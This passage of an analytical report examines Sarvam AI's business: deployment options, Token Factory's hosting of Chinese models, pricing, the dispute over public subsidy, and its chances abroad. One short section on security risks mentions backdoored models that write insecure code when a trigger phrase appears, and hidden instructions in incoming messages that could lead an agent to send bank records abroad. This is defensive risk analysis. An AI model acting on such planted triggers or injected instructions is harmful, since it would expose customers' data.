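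Both points are good reasons for a bank to run AI on machines it controls, but weaker reasons to choose Sarvam, since the bank can install another developer's open-weight model on the same machines. Sarvam's promise of ownership is credible for its 30B and 105B models because the licence would let a customer keep using them if Sarvam closed. But a voice agent also needs speech models, so a careful buyer would ask for similar rights over those.

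### What a customer gives up

Sarvam lets customers choose how much control they have over its systems. Sarvam manages everything on its own cloud, where capacity grows automatically with demand. In a private cloud, a closed-off part of a provider's data centre, the customer sets the security boundary and Sarvam still runs the software. Customers can also install the system on their own machines, which can be air-gapped, or isolated from outside networks.

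Sarvam describes its own cloud as the quickest way to get value. A customer that chooses its own premises has to buy enough GPUs for its busiest day, wait for delivery and employ people to look after them. If a lender's agents hold 200 conversations at once on most days and 2,000 just before instalments fall due, it needs enough GPUs on its premises for 2,000, and nine-tenths of them stand idle for most of the month, whereas on Sarvam's cloud it pays for what it uses.

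Air-gapped customers also get improvements later. The November version of 105B was far better at conversation than the February one by Sarvam's own tests, and the company could offer it to API customers at once. An air-gapped customer has to carry the new parameters in, test them and perhaps adjust its agents. Those agents also cannot search the web or pass a hard question to a stronger model elsewhere. These drawbacks outweigh the benefit of an air gap for most shops and software companies, but they are easy to justify for UIDAI, which holds identity data on over a billion people.

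Sarvam AI has signed a memorandum with C-DAC, a government computing research centre, to run its software on C-DAC's Indian-built systems. This is meant to reduce dependence on imported chips, which air-gapped machines may still contain.

Sarvam has less to sell to customers who fully own their AI systems. A call for proposals from the Indian Navy, published by iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation programme, requires that the Navy own the source code, training data and model parameters outright. Its staff must be able to retrain and redeploy the models without depending on the supplier. A supplier on those terms is paid once for a large job, and the customer has little obligation to buy from it again. Sarvam promises that customers can bring their own model and change suppliers without rewriting their workflows. That should reassure cautious buyers, but it means Sarvam has to keep earning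 their business through better support and applications.

### The criticism that few large companies use it

In a ThePrint column published on 17 June 2026, Vasu Eda argued that sovereign AI would fail if India's largest private companies did not build on it. Tata Group had announced one of the world's largest deployments of ChatGPT's business version, and Reliance had a $100 million joint venture with Meta based on Meta's Llama models. Eda thought those choices were probably right commercially, but he complained that he saw no comparable commitment to Sarvam.

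Eda's explanation was that nobody has to use Sarvam. The UPI payments network succeeded because every bank had to connect, and Aadhaar succeeded because every beneficiary had to enrol. An AI model improves when people use it on real problems, and companies will do that only if they expect to gain. Eda also thought that Sarvam was trying to be a research laboratory, a piece of public infrastructure and a commercial startup at once, with limited capital.

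He proposed four tests of whether a company was serious: a system in production with real users, a dedicated budget, one senior executive responsible for the result, and a public deadline for using Sarvam at a stated scale.

Tata Capital's voice agents were already handling real customers when Eda's column appeared, so he was wrong to suggest that Tata had nothing in use. NVIDIA also says that Sarvam's agents automate identity checks, sales and customer support for Tata Capital and Infosys. There is little evidence on his other tests. Tata Capital's chief digital officer, Shallu Kaushik, has publicly endorsed Sarvam, but an endorsement does not make someone answerable for the result. Sarvam's account of the project includes no budget or target date.

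Tata Capital also buys from Sarvam's rivals. According to Microsoft, the lender uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud to write notes assessing borrowers' credit. Tata Capital therefore uses Sarvam to talk to customers and an American model to help with lending decisions. Most large Indian companies may end up using Sarvam this way. That could still be a good business, because lenders make enormous numbers of calls, but it would not give India the independence that Eda wants.

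Sarvam doesn't have enough engineers to reach every institution, so its partner programme, Sarvam Circle, is recruiting companies that already work inside them. HCLTech and Thoughtworks build and install systems, and YCP India advises managers on where to use AI. IBM and HP supply the software and machines, MoEngage connects voice agents to marketing campaigns, and Amazon's cloud business lists Sarvam's models in its online marketplace. Partners are to work with Sarvam's engineers to turn trials into full services.

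If that works, Sarvam could take on many more projects without hiring at the same rate. But nearly all the named partners are sellers, so naming them doesn't answer the complaint about a lack of buyers. In announcing the YCP partnership, Sarvam concedes that most companies run scattered AI trials "with limited business value to show for it", which is close to Eda's diagnosis.

The defence agreement is the most prominent deal since the column appeared, but it is with the government, so it does little to rebut a criticism of private companies. It would be much stronger evidence against that criticism if a large bank or manufacturer published its Sarvam system's monthly user numbers and renewed the contract.

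### The reach of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

American AI companies are far better known to Indian users. Dhruvaraj cites estimates from Sensor Tower, which measures app use, that by May 2026 ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Gemini had 229 million and Claude had 72.3 million. Claude had grown fastest, from 13.3 million in December 2025. Many people use more than one, so the figures overlap.

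These figures count consumers who choose to open an app such as ChatGPT. They cannot be compared with Sarvam's two million conversations a day, which include calls where a borrower picks up the phone and finds a Sarvam agent on the line. They also do not show which model a bank uses in its call centre. But their consumer users do give the American companies an advantage in the market for office assistants such as Indus Cowork, because staff already know the American products and may ask for them.

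Indian consumers spent about ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT's app between April and June 2026 and about ₹62.2 crore on Claude's. Each app took in more in those three months than Sarvam did in the whole year to March. But ChatGPT's revenue came to only about ₹3.40 per monthly user for the quarter. An Indian company without a rich foreign market to subsidise free users would struggle to survive on that. This is a good reason for Sarvam to concentrate on banks, insurers and government departments.

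## Token Factory and the dispute over Chinese models

On 16 November 2026, a week after naming Sreedharan president, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs its own models and other developers' open-weight models on GPUs in India. Customers use all the models through one API and pay for the tokens they use, without needing their own GPUs. Most of the outside models are Chinese. Within days, Sarvam was defending itself against critics who thought a company with public backing to build Indian AI should not be selling Chinese models.

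The plan is older than Sreedharan's appointment. Sarvam announced a service called Sarvam Inference in July, while he was still at Google, and Dhruvaraj mentioned the company's inference platform in August. By early September, developers with special permission could use two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2, in a trial version described in Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Token Factory brought newer models and opened several of them to anyone with a Sarvam account. Sreedharan has to find customers for a service that other people designed.

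### How the service handles a request

Token Factory accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so developers who already use that format can switch by changing the address their software sends requests to and choosing a model by name. Most of their code stays the same. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes three parts of the service: an engine that runs the model on GPUs, a cache that stores work from earlier prompts, and a control plane that sends each request to suitable GPUs and adjusts capacity to demand.

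The engine works in two stages, called prefill and decode. Prefill processes the whole prompt, including any documents and earlier conversation, and computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token. Decode then generates the answer one token at a time, using those numbers at every step. Prefill handles thousands of tokens in parallel, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU calculates. Decode fetches parameters from memory again for each new token, so its speed depends mainly on memory speed. If both stages share a GPU, one customer's long prompt can delay another customer's half-finished answer, so large hosts often give each stage its own GPUs.

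The hard part is deciding how many GPUs each group should have. A law firm that submits a 50,000-token contract for a 200-token summary needs almost entirely prefill, while a retailer that wants long product descriptions from one-line prompts needs almost entirely decode. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, reports that the best ratio is difficult to find and changes with the number of simultaneous requests. A host that picks the wrong ratio has idle GPUs in one group while customers wait for the other.

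The cache reduces the work of prefill. Suppose an insurer's staff ask 20 questions of 100 tokens each about one 8,000-token policy document. Without a cache, the engine processes the document again with each question, for a total of 162,000 input tokens. With a cache, it processes the document once and then only the questions, for a total of 10,000. At Sarvam's prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the input would cost about ₹2.27 without a cache and ₹0.18 with one, including a small charge for the 152,000 tokens that the engine retrieves from the cache.

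This works only if the prompts begin identically, because the numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If the insurer's software puts the question before the document, or adds the current time at the top, the engine has to process the whole document again. The control plane also has to send each question to a GPU that can reach the stored numbers quickly. If it too strictly favors those GPUs, a popular document will overload one GPU while others are idle, so it has to balance the processing saved against the time spent in the queue.

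### Catalogue and prices

The table lists the main text-generating models, with prices in rupees per million tokens before tax. The prices come from the late-November version of Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai, China | 13.5 | 2.5 | 45 |
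| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 14 | 0.25 | 55 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 18 | 5 | 230 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 115 | 4 | 350 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 126 | 20 | 390 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 200 | 20 | 950 |

Six of the eight models are Chinese and one is Sarvam's own. This count excludes variants of the same model and models that return scores instead of text, such as Prism. Five are open to any customer. Sarvam enables the other three, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B, for individual organisations on request.

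Sarvam 105B, Sarvam AI's flagship, became the cheapest only after the company cut its output price by more than half. An earlier version of Sarvam's price list, also from November, listed it at ₹15 for input, ₹5 for cached input and ₹60 for output, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already cost ₹14, ₹0.25 and ₹55. Both models' prices are introductory.

Customers can also pay more for faster output. The standard version of V4.1 Flash generates about 80 tokens per second, and an "interactive" version generates more than 200, according to Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*. At those speeds, a 1,000-token answer takes about 12 seconds on the standard version and less than five on the interactive one. The interactive version costs nearly twice as much, at ₹25 for input and ₹105 for output, probably because fewer customers can share each GPU at that speed.

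Sarvam publishes guides for customers who want to move from OpenRouter, Fireworks AI or Together AI, three American services that offer many of the same kinds of model. LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to many model suppliers, converts Sarvam's rupee prices at ₹94 to the dollar. At that rate, V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens, and the full GLM-5.3 costs $1.34 and $4.15. Sarvam describes the service as cost-effective but doesn't compare its prices with those of other hosts in its price list.

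They should compare the cached price as carefully as the other two. An AI agent working through a long task resends the whole conversation at every step, so most of its input may come from the cache. If 90 per cent does, a million input tokens cost ₹1.63 on V4.1 Flash and ₹3.60 on GLM-5.3 Flash, even though GLM-5.3 Flash is cheaper for both fresh input and output. Cached prices could also reverse a comparison between two hosts of the same model.

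Call centres need reliable responses as well as low prices. LiteLLM warns that some requests to Sarvam 105B stall without an answer when sent through the newer of Sarvam's two APIs, and it sends requests for that model through the older API.

### Who paid for the GPUs

The first complaint was about public money. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributed the anger to the subsidised computing Sarvam had received from the IndiaAI Mission. If that subsidy were also paying for Token Factory, Indian taxpayers would be helping to distribute DeepSeek.

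The founders denied it. Raghavan told Bloomberg that the service had its own infrastructure and that the chips were "entirely funded by private money". On 23 November, Kumar said in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) that Sarvam had bought or rented the GPUs for Token Factory privately. He said the subsidy had supported the training of 105B and had gone to the GPU suppliers, not to Sarvam.

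His last point adds little, since a subsidy paid to a landlord still lowers the tenant's rent. The rest is plausible. The six-month public allocation was for training a model and should have ended well before Token Factory opened. The money Sarvam raised over the summer would also have more than covered the GPUs.

On 25 November S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said the government had found no misuse of IndiaAI Mission support in Sarvam's commercial services, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Amar Ujala's Hindi report, *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), gave the reasoning that the support was for developing Indian models and the company's commercial services were separate.

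Krishnan's ministry runs the programme, and the government was expected to become a small shareholder in Sarvam, so his statement carries less weight than an outside audit would. But the statement fits what is known about the award, which paid for a model and left Sarvam free to run a business.

A weaker form of the complaint is valid, because the public did contribute indirectly to Token Factory. Public computing helped Sarvam build 105B, and the investors who funded the new GPUs were buying into a company that already had that model. But the same would be true of anything Sarvam did after 2025, and attracting private money was presumably one of the programme's aims.

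### The "digital colony" speech

Other critics asked whether Sarvam still believed in its mission. On 17 November, the day after the launch, Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that foreign AI models could turn India into a "digital colony". He called for sovereign technology and AI that people could use by voice in Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The warning fit poorly with a catalogue in which seven of the eight main models were foreign.

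The speech and the service are consistent if the harm comes from sending data abroad. Raghavan told Bloomberg that any model on outside servers creates a risk of "data exfiltration", in which someone takes data without permission. Without services like Token Factory, he said, Indians would pay for tokens "and then double-pay with their own data". He compared data to a colony's raw material, because foreign companies use it to improve products that they sell back to India. When DeepSeek's model runs on an Indian GPU, it sends no data back to DeepSeek, so Indians pay only for the tokens.

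Token Factory gives India control over where the data goes and who operates the machines, but India would still depend on foreign developers to improve most of the models. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its parameters, Sarvam could keep running V4.1 Flash for years but would have no successor to offer. Its trial version ran V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 in September and had moved to V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 by November. Customers used to upgrades at that pace would soon look for another provider.

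Kumar answered the critics mainly with economics. Building models takes a great deal of capital, and selling tokens brings in revenue that makes the business sustainable. He also told Bloomberg, "We haven't changed our motto," and said Sarvam would continue to build models for India and would be a full-stack company. The economic argument is reasonable if hosting earns a profit and does not take GPUs that Sarvam needs for research. Bordoloi (2026) was also hopeful, calling India's AI glass half full in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*.

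There is some evidence of a sensible division of labour between the models. In September Sarvam warned in its documentation that it had not tuned DeepSeek V4 Flash for Indian languages, and told customers to use 105B for work in those languages. Because Sarvam's prepaid credits work across its APIs, a startup could use one account to run DeepSeek for long documents and code and Sarvam's own models for phone calls in Marathi.

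Under the Growth plan, which costs ₹49,999 a month, a customer can send 1,000 requests a minute to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 300 to Sarvam's own 105B. Sarvam attributes the lower limit to the computing power that 105B requires. Customers with busy applications may therefore find it easier to use the Chinese model than Sarvam's own.

### What running a model in India protects

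Once Sarvam has copied a DeepSeek model's parameters, DeepSeek cannot see the prompts or answers, change Sarvam's copy, or switch it off. A Chinese court or ministry could not obtain an Indian bank's data from DeepSeek, because DeepSeek would never have had it. People who use DeepSeek's own app have none of this protection. Many of those who have publicly voiced alarm seem to have missed this difference.

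However, moving the file to India does not change how the model behaves. In a Mumbai data centre, it will still repeat what it learned in training about the disputed border between India and China. A developer could also train a model to write slightly insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and an engineer who examined the parameters might never notice. This risk exists with any model whose training the customer cannot inspect, including American models.

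The danger grows when the model controls other software. In an ordinary chat, a bad answer reaches a person, who may spot it. But if an agent has access to a bank's email and customer records, instructions hidden in an incoming message could trick it into sending those records out of the country. Hosting the model locally would not prevent this, so the bank would have to restrict what the agent can do, block outside connections the agent does not need, and have people check any code it writes.

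Sarvam leaves much of this testing to the customer. It said in September that it handled access, billing and availability for DeepSeek V4 Flash but did "not tune or evaluate this model". A small startup might accept that, but a bank would want to run its own tests or pay someone else to run them.

The company hosting a model is another weak point. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that underground markets now charge about $1,000 a terabyte for prompts, reasoning and answers taken from inference providers. The material can include access tokens for software repositories, maps of internal networks and the addresses of core banking systems. They also cite a report by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, about providers that lost data or ignored customers' instructions not to keep it.

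None of these incidents, as described, involved Sarvam. But a leak from an Indian data centre would do the same damage as one from an American data centre, although Indian authorities could investigate it more easily. Because the cache holds data derived from customers' prompts, a careful customer would ask how long Sarvam keeps that data and whether it separates one company's data from another's.

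Government rules may eventually determine whether the most sensitive buyers can use Chinese models. On 9 November, the day of Sreedharan's appointment, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that officials might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to give priority to Indian models and avoid foreign companies' frontier systems. Such a rule would depend on who developed the model, so hosting DeepSeek in India might not make it acceptable. The rule would help Sarvam sell its 105B model to the armed forces while still selling DeepSeek to other customers.

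### Is government policy to blame?

Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Venkatanarayanan, a security and digital policy researcher, consider the questions about Sarvam legitimate because a company that takes public support must remain accountable for the capabilities it was expected to develop. But they blame government policy more than the company. They think the government has chosen a few companies to back, when an industry also needs makers of chips, software libraries, datasets and security products, and many small companies that can fail and try again.

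They rely on ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for ₹1,058 crore, or 83 per cent of the ₹1,275 crore committed. Government departments and state-owned companies received 12.5 per cent. Researchers, students and fellows received ₹10.14 crore, or 0.8 per cent, and some of them got just ₹18.

Training a large model costs thousands of times more than a typical university experiment, which partly justifies the model builders' 83 per cent share. The researchers' 0.8 per cent is harder to defend, because the government could double it for another ₹10 crore, about 1 per cent of what it committed to the model builders.

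Their argument explains the lack of Indian alternatives better than it explains Sarvam's decision. A broader industry might have produced more Indian open-weight models for Token Factory to host, as well as companies able to test the Chinese models. They are right that India needs a security standard for inference providers, because without one even a well-run host cannot easily prove it is trustworthy.

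Sarvam would probably have hosted DeepSeek even under a better policy, because customers want the model, its parameters are free to download, and Sarvam has GPUs to keep in use. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also call for patient capital, which would let companies spend years on research before they earn much. Sarvam had just raised more of it than any other Indian company in its field, but still wanted the revenue from selling tokens.

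### What a host can earn

Open-weight models are usually free for any host to obtain. NVIDIA points out that when a developer releases a model like DeepSeek V4, free serving software such as vLLM has instructions for running it on Blackwell chips the same day. Any company with enough GPUs can then offer the same product. The request format is standard, so customers can switch from Fireworks AI to Sarvam with little effort, and can leave Sarvam just as easily.

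When several companies sell an identical product, the price tends to fall towards the costs of the most efficient seller. A host's costs are mostly fixed, because a GPU costs about the same whether or not anyone is using it. Suppose a GPU costs ₹140 an hour and would bring in ₹200 an hour if it were always busy. The host breaks even when the GPU is busy 70 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, the GPU brings in ₹170 an hour, a margin of 18 per cent. If a rival then cuts its prices by 15 per cent and the host has to match the cut, revenue falls to ₹144.50 an hour and the margin to 3 per cent.

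Better engineering can restore the margin for a while. NVIDIA reports that its work with Sarvam made inference for the 30B model four times faster on Blackwell chips than it was on H100s when the work began. A host that gets four times as many tokens from each chip can undercut one that does not. But part of that gain comes from the chips, which anyone can buy, and many of the other improvements spread quickly through free software.

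At launch, Sarvam said Token Factory was serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. Sarvam also reports roughly ten million API calls a day, most of which are short speech requests. That count probably leaves out most of the Token Factory traffic, because including it would mean an average of about 45,000 tokens per call.

The revenue depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. If all 450 billion tokens were fresh input, they would bring in ₹6.3 million a day, or about ₹230 crore a year, five times Sarvam's FY26 revenue. A more realistic mix for AI agents might be 90 per cent cached input, 8 per cent fresh input and 2 per cent output. The average price would then be about ₹2.45 per million tokens, and the yearly total about ₹40 crore. That would still be nearly as much as Sarvam's entire FY26 revenue, but it assumes that customers pay the list price and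 that Sarvam's own products account for little of the use.

Sarvam would take in about ₹46,000 an hour under the second estimate. Blackwell chips cost more to rent than H100s, so even at the H100 rate of ₹140 an hour, that would cover at most about 330 of them, roughly a sixth of those available to Sarvam. If serving the traffic takes more chips than that, Sarvam is losing money on it even before paying its engineers.

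Sarvam faces less price competition for customers that must keep their data in India, because they cannot use a host that runs its GPUs only in the United States. But its strongest rivals remain, since Yotta and Krutrim also rent out GPUs in India and could host the same models, and the American cloud companies have data centres there.

Sarvam has more control over prices for speech. Around the time it cut the price of 105B in late November, it doubled the price of Bulbul v4 Flash's speech from ₹1 to ₹2 per 1,000 characters. Bulbul's voices are Sarvam's own, so customers who like them have fewer alternatives. Sarvam's voice agents start at ₹3 a minute, the price of about 124,000 tokens on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, assuming three input tokens for each output token and no caching. Token Factory may therefore be most useful to Sreedharan for filling GPUs that would otherwise sit idle and attracting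 developers who later buy voice agents.

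## Selling outside India

By early December 2026, Sarvam had not announced a customer, sales office or contract outside India, so the word "global" in Business Today's question describes an ambition more than an existing business. Developers abroad can download its open-weight models and some may use its API, but Sarvam has not described any foreign business built on either.

Sarvam's only known presence outside India is Devendra Chaplot, a researcher. He is helping with its trillion-parameter model from Palo Alto, California, according to AskFuzz's *IIT Bombay alumnus joins Sarvam as AI adviser*. He is close to other AI researchers there, but his job is not to sell to Californian companies.

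Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) ends with the slogan "Building from India for the World", but every deployment it describes is Indian. These deployments include voice agents that collected data from 17 million farmers for the Ministry of Agriculture, and a renewal campaign for an insurer with 45 million policyholders. In the same announcement, Raghavan said he wanted to spread the technology widely in India. Sarvam also promises that its partner programme will reach every institution "in the country". The mention there of customers in "India and beyond" came from an HCLTech executive, Sandeep Kumar Saxena, whose comment Sarvam published.

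To be a global full-stack company, Sarvam would also have to sell computing abroad, which is the hardest part. Indian banks can use Token Factory without sending data out of the country, but a bank in Nairobi or Jakarta would be sending its data to India. Raghavan warned Indians against that kind of dependence in his "digital colony" speech, which Business Standard reported. To offer foreign banks the same protection, Sarvam would need GPUs in their countries. At ₹140 an hour each, even 1,000 GPUs would cost about ₹123 crore a year, or 2.7 times Sarvam's FY26 revenue, and Sarvam would need enough local customers to keep them busy. Its first foreign sales are therefore more likely to be models and engineering that run on someone else's machines.

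### Through HCLTech's clients

HCLTech is Sarvam's most concrete route to customers outside India. When it invested in June, HCLTech said in a stock exchange filing that it would develop models and AI services with Sarvam "for its global client base". It also planned to take Sarvam's multilingual technology to governments and companies abroad, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech to acquire 10.46 per cent stake in Sarvam AI*.

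The companies have not published terms for this work, but HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, has described the general approach. If a European manufacturer wanted an assistant that answers its engineers' questions from its manuals, for example, HCLTech would hold the contract, prepare the documents and choose a model to start from. Sarvam's researchers would help train a small language model on the documents. The finished model would run on the manufacturer's machines, and HCLTech would connect it to other software and maintain it.

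HCLTech would therefore manage the customer relationship, as it would in a full-stack contract in India. It would probably also keep most of the money, since Vijayakumar expects small models to create new demand for engineering services, including a lot of data preparation for every client. HCLTech can use Sarvam 30B and 105B for free, so Sarvam would have to charge for its researchers' time or for models it has not released.

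In the quarter to September, HCLTech's revenue from what it calls advanced AI reached an annual rate of $876 million. If Sarvam received 1 per cent of that, it would earn $8.8 million a year, almost twice its FY26 revenue. But much of HCLTech's AI revenue comes from work that doesn't need Sarvam's models, such as fitting out data centres.

On HCLTech's July earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company could take Sarvam's low-cost models to clients worldwide and whether it was already discussing this. Vijayakumar called Sarvam "a very good option" and said the closer partnership would help HCLTech do the work better. But he said the model "need not be Sarvam", and he didn't name a client or confirm any discussions. Earlier, he had presented the investment mainly as a way into the Indian market, where HCLTech's revenue had grown 16.9 per cent in a year, against 0.1 per cent in Europe.

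Sarvam's models could also reach foreign companies without those companies choosing them. Vijayakumar said HCLTech would use part of its planned data-centre capacity for managed services, in which it runs a client's IT for an agreed price. HCLTech has not said which models it will use, but if a Sarvam model running in Odisha answered a British retailer's IT help requests, HCLTech would pay Sarvam in India, and the retailer might not care whose model it was. This may be the easiest way for Sarvam to earn foreign revenue, though it would do little to make Sarvam known abroad.

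### HCLTech's agreement with Cohere

On 17 November, eight days after Sreedharan's appointment, HCLTech (2026) announced a partnership with Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells sovereign AI. HCLTech became one of Cohere's preferred firms for installing its systems in Canada and Germany. The two will start with insurance, financial services and manufacturing, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech and Cohere Plan Sovereign AI Projects in Canada and Germany* (2026). They plan to have HCLTech's engineers work with Cohere's models and North, its platform for AI agents. One proposed system would check insurance claims against rules that differ between jurisdictions.

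This is very close to the business Sarvam might have hoped to do through HCLTech. The industries overlap with Sarvam's, and Cohere also lets customers choose where their data is kept. HCLTech owns part of Sarvam but chose another supplier for two large foreign markets.

Sarvam would have struggled to compete with Cohere in Canada, where Cohere is based, or in Germany, where it has been building a business. That limits the damage from HCLTech's choice of Cohere as a partner. There is also no sign yet that the partnership has produced sales. EconoTimes reported that the companies had disclosed no customers, contract value or deployment dates. But they hope to expand the partnership worldwide. HCLTech could then offer clients in the Gulf or South-East Asia either Cohere's models or Sarvam's, and Sarvam would need to give those clients a better reason to choose it than HCLTech's shareholding.

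Other IT services companies are making similar arrangements. In July Cognizant, an American company with a large Indian workforce, announced a partnership with the European AI developer Domyn to sell sovereign AI in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If IT services companies keep choosing a local supplier for each region, HCLTech will mostly offer Sarvam in India.

### What would work in other countries

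Some of Sarvam's speech work would be useful abroad immediately, because several Indian languages are also spoken elsewhere. CIO Insider reported that Sarvam's transcription model, Saaras, covers 22 languages, including Bengali and Tamil. Bengali is the national language of Bangladesh, and Tamil is an official language of Sri Lanka and Singapore. About nine million Indians live in the Gulf states, and a bank there that handles their transfers home might want a voice agent in Malayalam or Hindi. Sarvam could sell it one without gathering much new data. Bangladesh would need more work, since a model that transcribes callers in Kolkata accurately may do badly with callers in Chittagong. A phone company there could test this cheaply by running a few thousand of its own recordings through Saaras.

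To support Swahili or Indonesian, Sarvam would have to collect new recordings. Its engineers' experience with gathering speech from noisy phone lines and handling people who mix two languages would save time. But the million hours of audio behind Saaras would help much less, and a local university or phone company might already have better recordings. The Press Information Bureau praised Sarvam for building AI "specifically for India", but that focus is a drawback when selling to customers in Nairobi.

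Sarvam's low prices should carry over better to foreign markets, and they may even matter more in rich countries. Its voice agents start at ₹3 a minute, or about 3 cents. An Indian call-centre worker who earns an assumed ₹25,000 a month and spends half of each shift talking costs nearly ₹5 per minute of conversation. Using the agent instead would save about ₹2 a minute, before installation costs. An American worker who earns $18 an hour and also talks for half the shift costs 60 cents per minute of conversation, so the saving would be about 57 cents.

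But most of those American calls are in English, where Sarvam has no obvious advantage in quality and faces far more competitors. An American company that could save 57 cents a minute could afford a supplier that charges several times as much as Sarvam but makes fewer mistakes. Sarvam's price matters more in poorer countries, where wages are so low that a difference of a few cents determines whether automation is worthwhile, but customers there also have less to spend.

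Laws about where data may go are more likely than distance to rule out a server in India. Light in an optical cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel from London to Mumbai, 7,200 kilometres away, and back. Indirect cable routes add to that. A caller might notice a slightly slower reply, but Sarvam and Nvidia allowed the language model one second to produce its first token.

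Sarvam can avoid both problems by installing its systems on a customer's own machines, and this strength should carry over best to other countries. The compressed version of 105B fits on a single workstation card, which a hospital in Colombo can buy as easily as one in Chennai. The Aadhaar service also shows that Sarvam's engineers can install a system on a network with no outside connection. But they would have to do that work on site, and a small company can support only a limited number of foreign sites. Sreedharan would be taking those engineers away from Indian banks and insurers, so each foreign customer would have to pay enough to justify it.

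Sarvam would not have the same advantages with foreign governments as it has with India's. A foreign ministry might be impressed by the survey of 17 million farmers, but it would still run its own trial and would probably prefer a supplier it could sue locally. Other governments also lack India's reason to subsidise Sarvam's computing.

### Can a country buy sovereignty from India?

A government that wants to stop depending on foreign AI has no obvious reason to choose an Indian supplier over an American one. An Indonesian minister could warn just as persuasively against becoming a digital colony of India. In the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025), procurement minister Joël Lightbound stressed "home-grown innovators" and wanted his government to become a strong market for Canadian AI. Indian officials talk about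 Sarvam in much the same way.

Many of the richer potential customers are also trying to build their own systems. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that want alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Sarvam would face a subsidised local competitor in most of them. Countries such as Nepal and Sri Lanka are less likely to train their own large models and have more reason to consider an Indian one, but their governments have much smaller budgets.

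Sarvam can best reply with the argument it made for hosting DeepSeek in India, that control depends on who runs the model. Another country's ministry running Sarvam's 105B model on its own machines would be as independent of Sarvam as Token Factory is of DeepSeek. It would need Sarvam only for new versions.

This reply is convincing, but it doesn't give the ministry a reason to pay Sarvam, because other open-weight models offer the same control. The ministry could also download 105B and hire a local company to adapt it, much as Sarvam adapted a Mistral model to make Sarvam-M. Mistral had released its model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Sarvam didn't have to pay for it. A developer in Dhaka could now adapt Sarvam's model without paying Sarvam.

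Private companies may be easier to sell to than governments, because they usually mean something different by sovereignty. Vijayakumar argued in July that companies want to keep their data and know-how out of someone else's models. Sarvam already makes that case to Indian companies. An Italian insurer that wants control over its customer records needs to run the model on its own machines, but it may not mind that the engineers came from Bengaluru. European companies have bought IT services from Indian firms for decades. They may also be more willing to try a supplier from outside the United States after the June order that cut off access to Claude's most capable models.

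### How Cohere and Mistral expanded

Cohere has gone furthest in combining support from its own government with expansion abroad. It was founded in Toronto in 2019, before Sarvam. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian government to explore how AI could improve public services. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer with close ties to German institutions. Schwarz Group companies, part of the German retailer that owns Lidl, committed $600 million in financing, according to CIO Influence's *Sovereign AI for the World*.

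The Canadian government then increased its support for Cohere. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Canada was investing as part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion. In return, Cohere promised to stay Canadian.

Cohere's example suggests that a company with public backing at home can still expand abroad, and that it can get around the preference for national suppliers by becoming partly local. A German ministry that would hesitate to buy from a Canadian company may feel differently if German researchers work on the model and a German company helps pay for it. The promise to Ottawa could make it harder to win over German buyers, because they may wonder whose interests come first in a dispute.

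All this money is investment, though, so it is evidence that governments and large companies will finance such an expansion, but not that foreign customers will make it profitable. Ottawa's stake alone is also worth more than three times the roughly $349 million Sarvam has raised since 2023, even if the Canadian figures are in Canadian dollars. The Indian government's expected stake in Sarvam is tiny compared with Ottawa's.

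Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is closer to Sarvam in age, so Sarvam's late start cannot explain the whole gap. Mistral also had much more to spend on models and computing. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, nearly six times Sarvam's total, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. That gave Mistral a lead investor from outside France that was an industrial company and could use its models. HCLTech could be similarly valuable to Sarvam, but it is Indian and mainly resells and installs technology for others.

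Sarvam could copy the German part of Cohere's plan on a smaller scale. A phone company or banking group in Indonesia or the Gulf could pay for local GPUs, supply recordings in its customers' languages and introduce Sarvam to the national government. HCLTech can introduce Sarvam to multinational clients, but it is also a foreign company in those countries.
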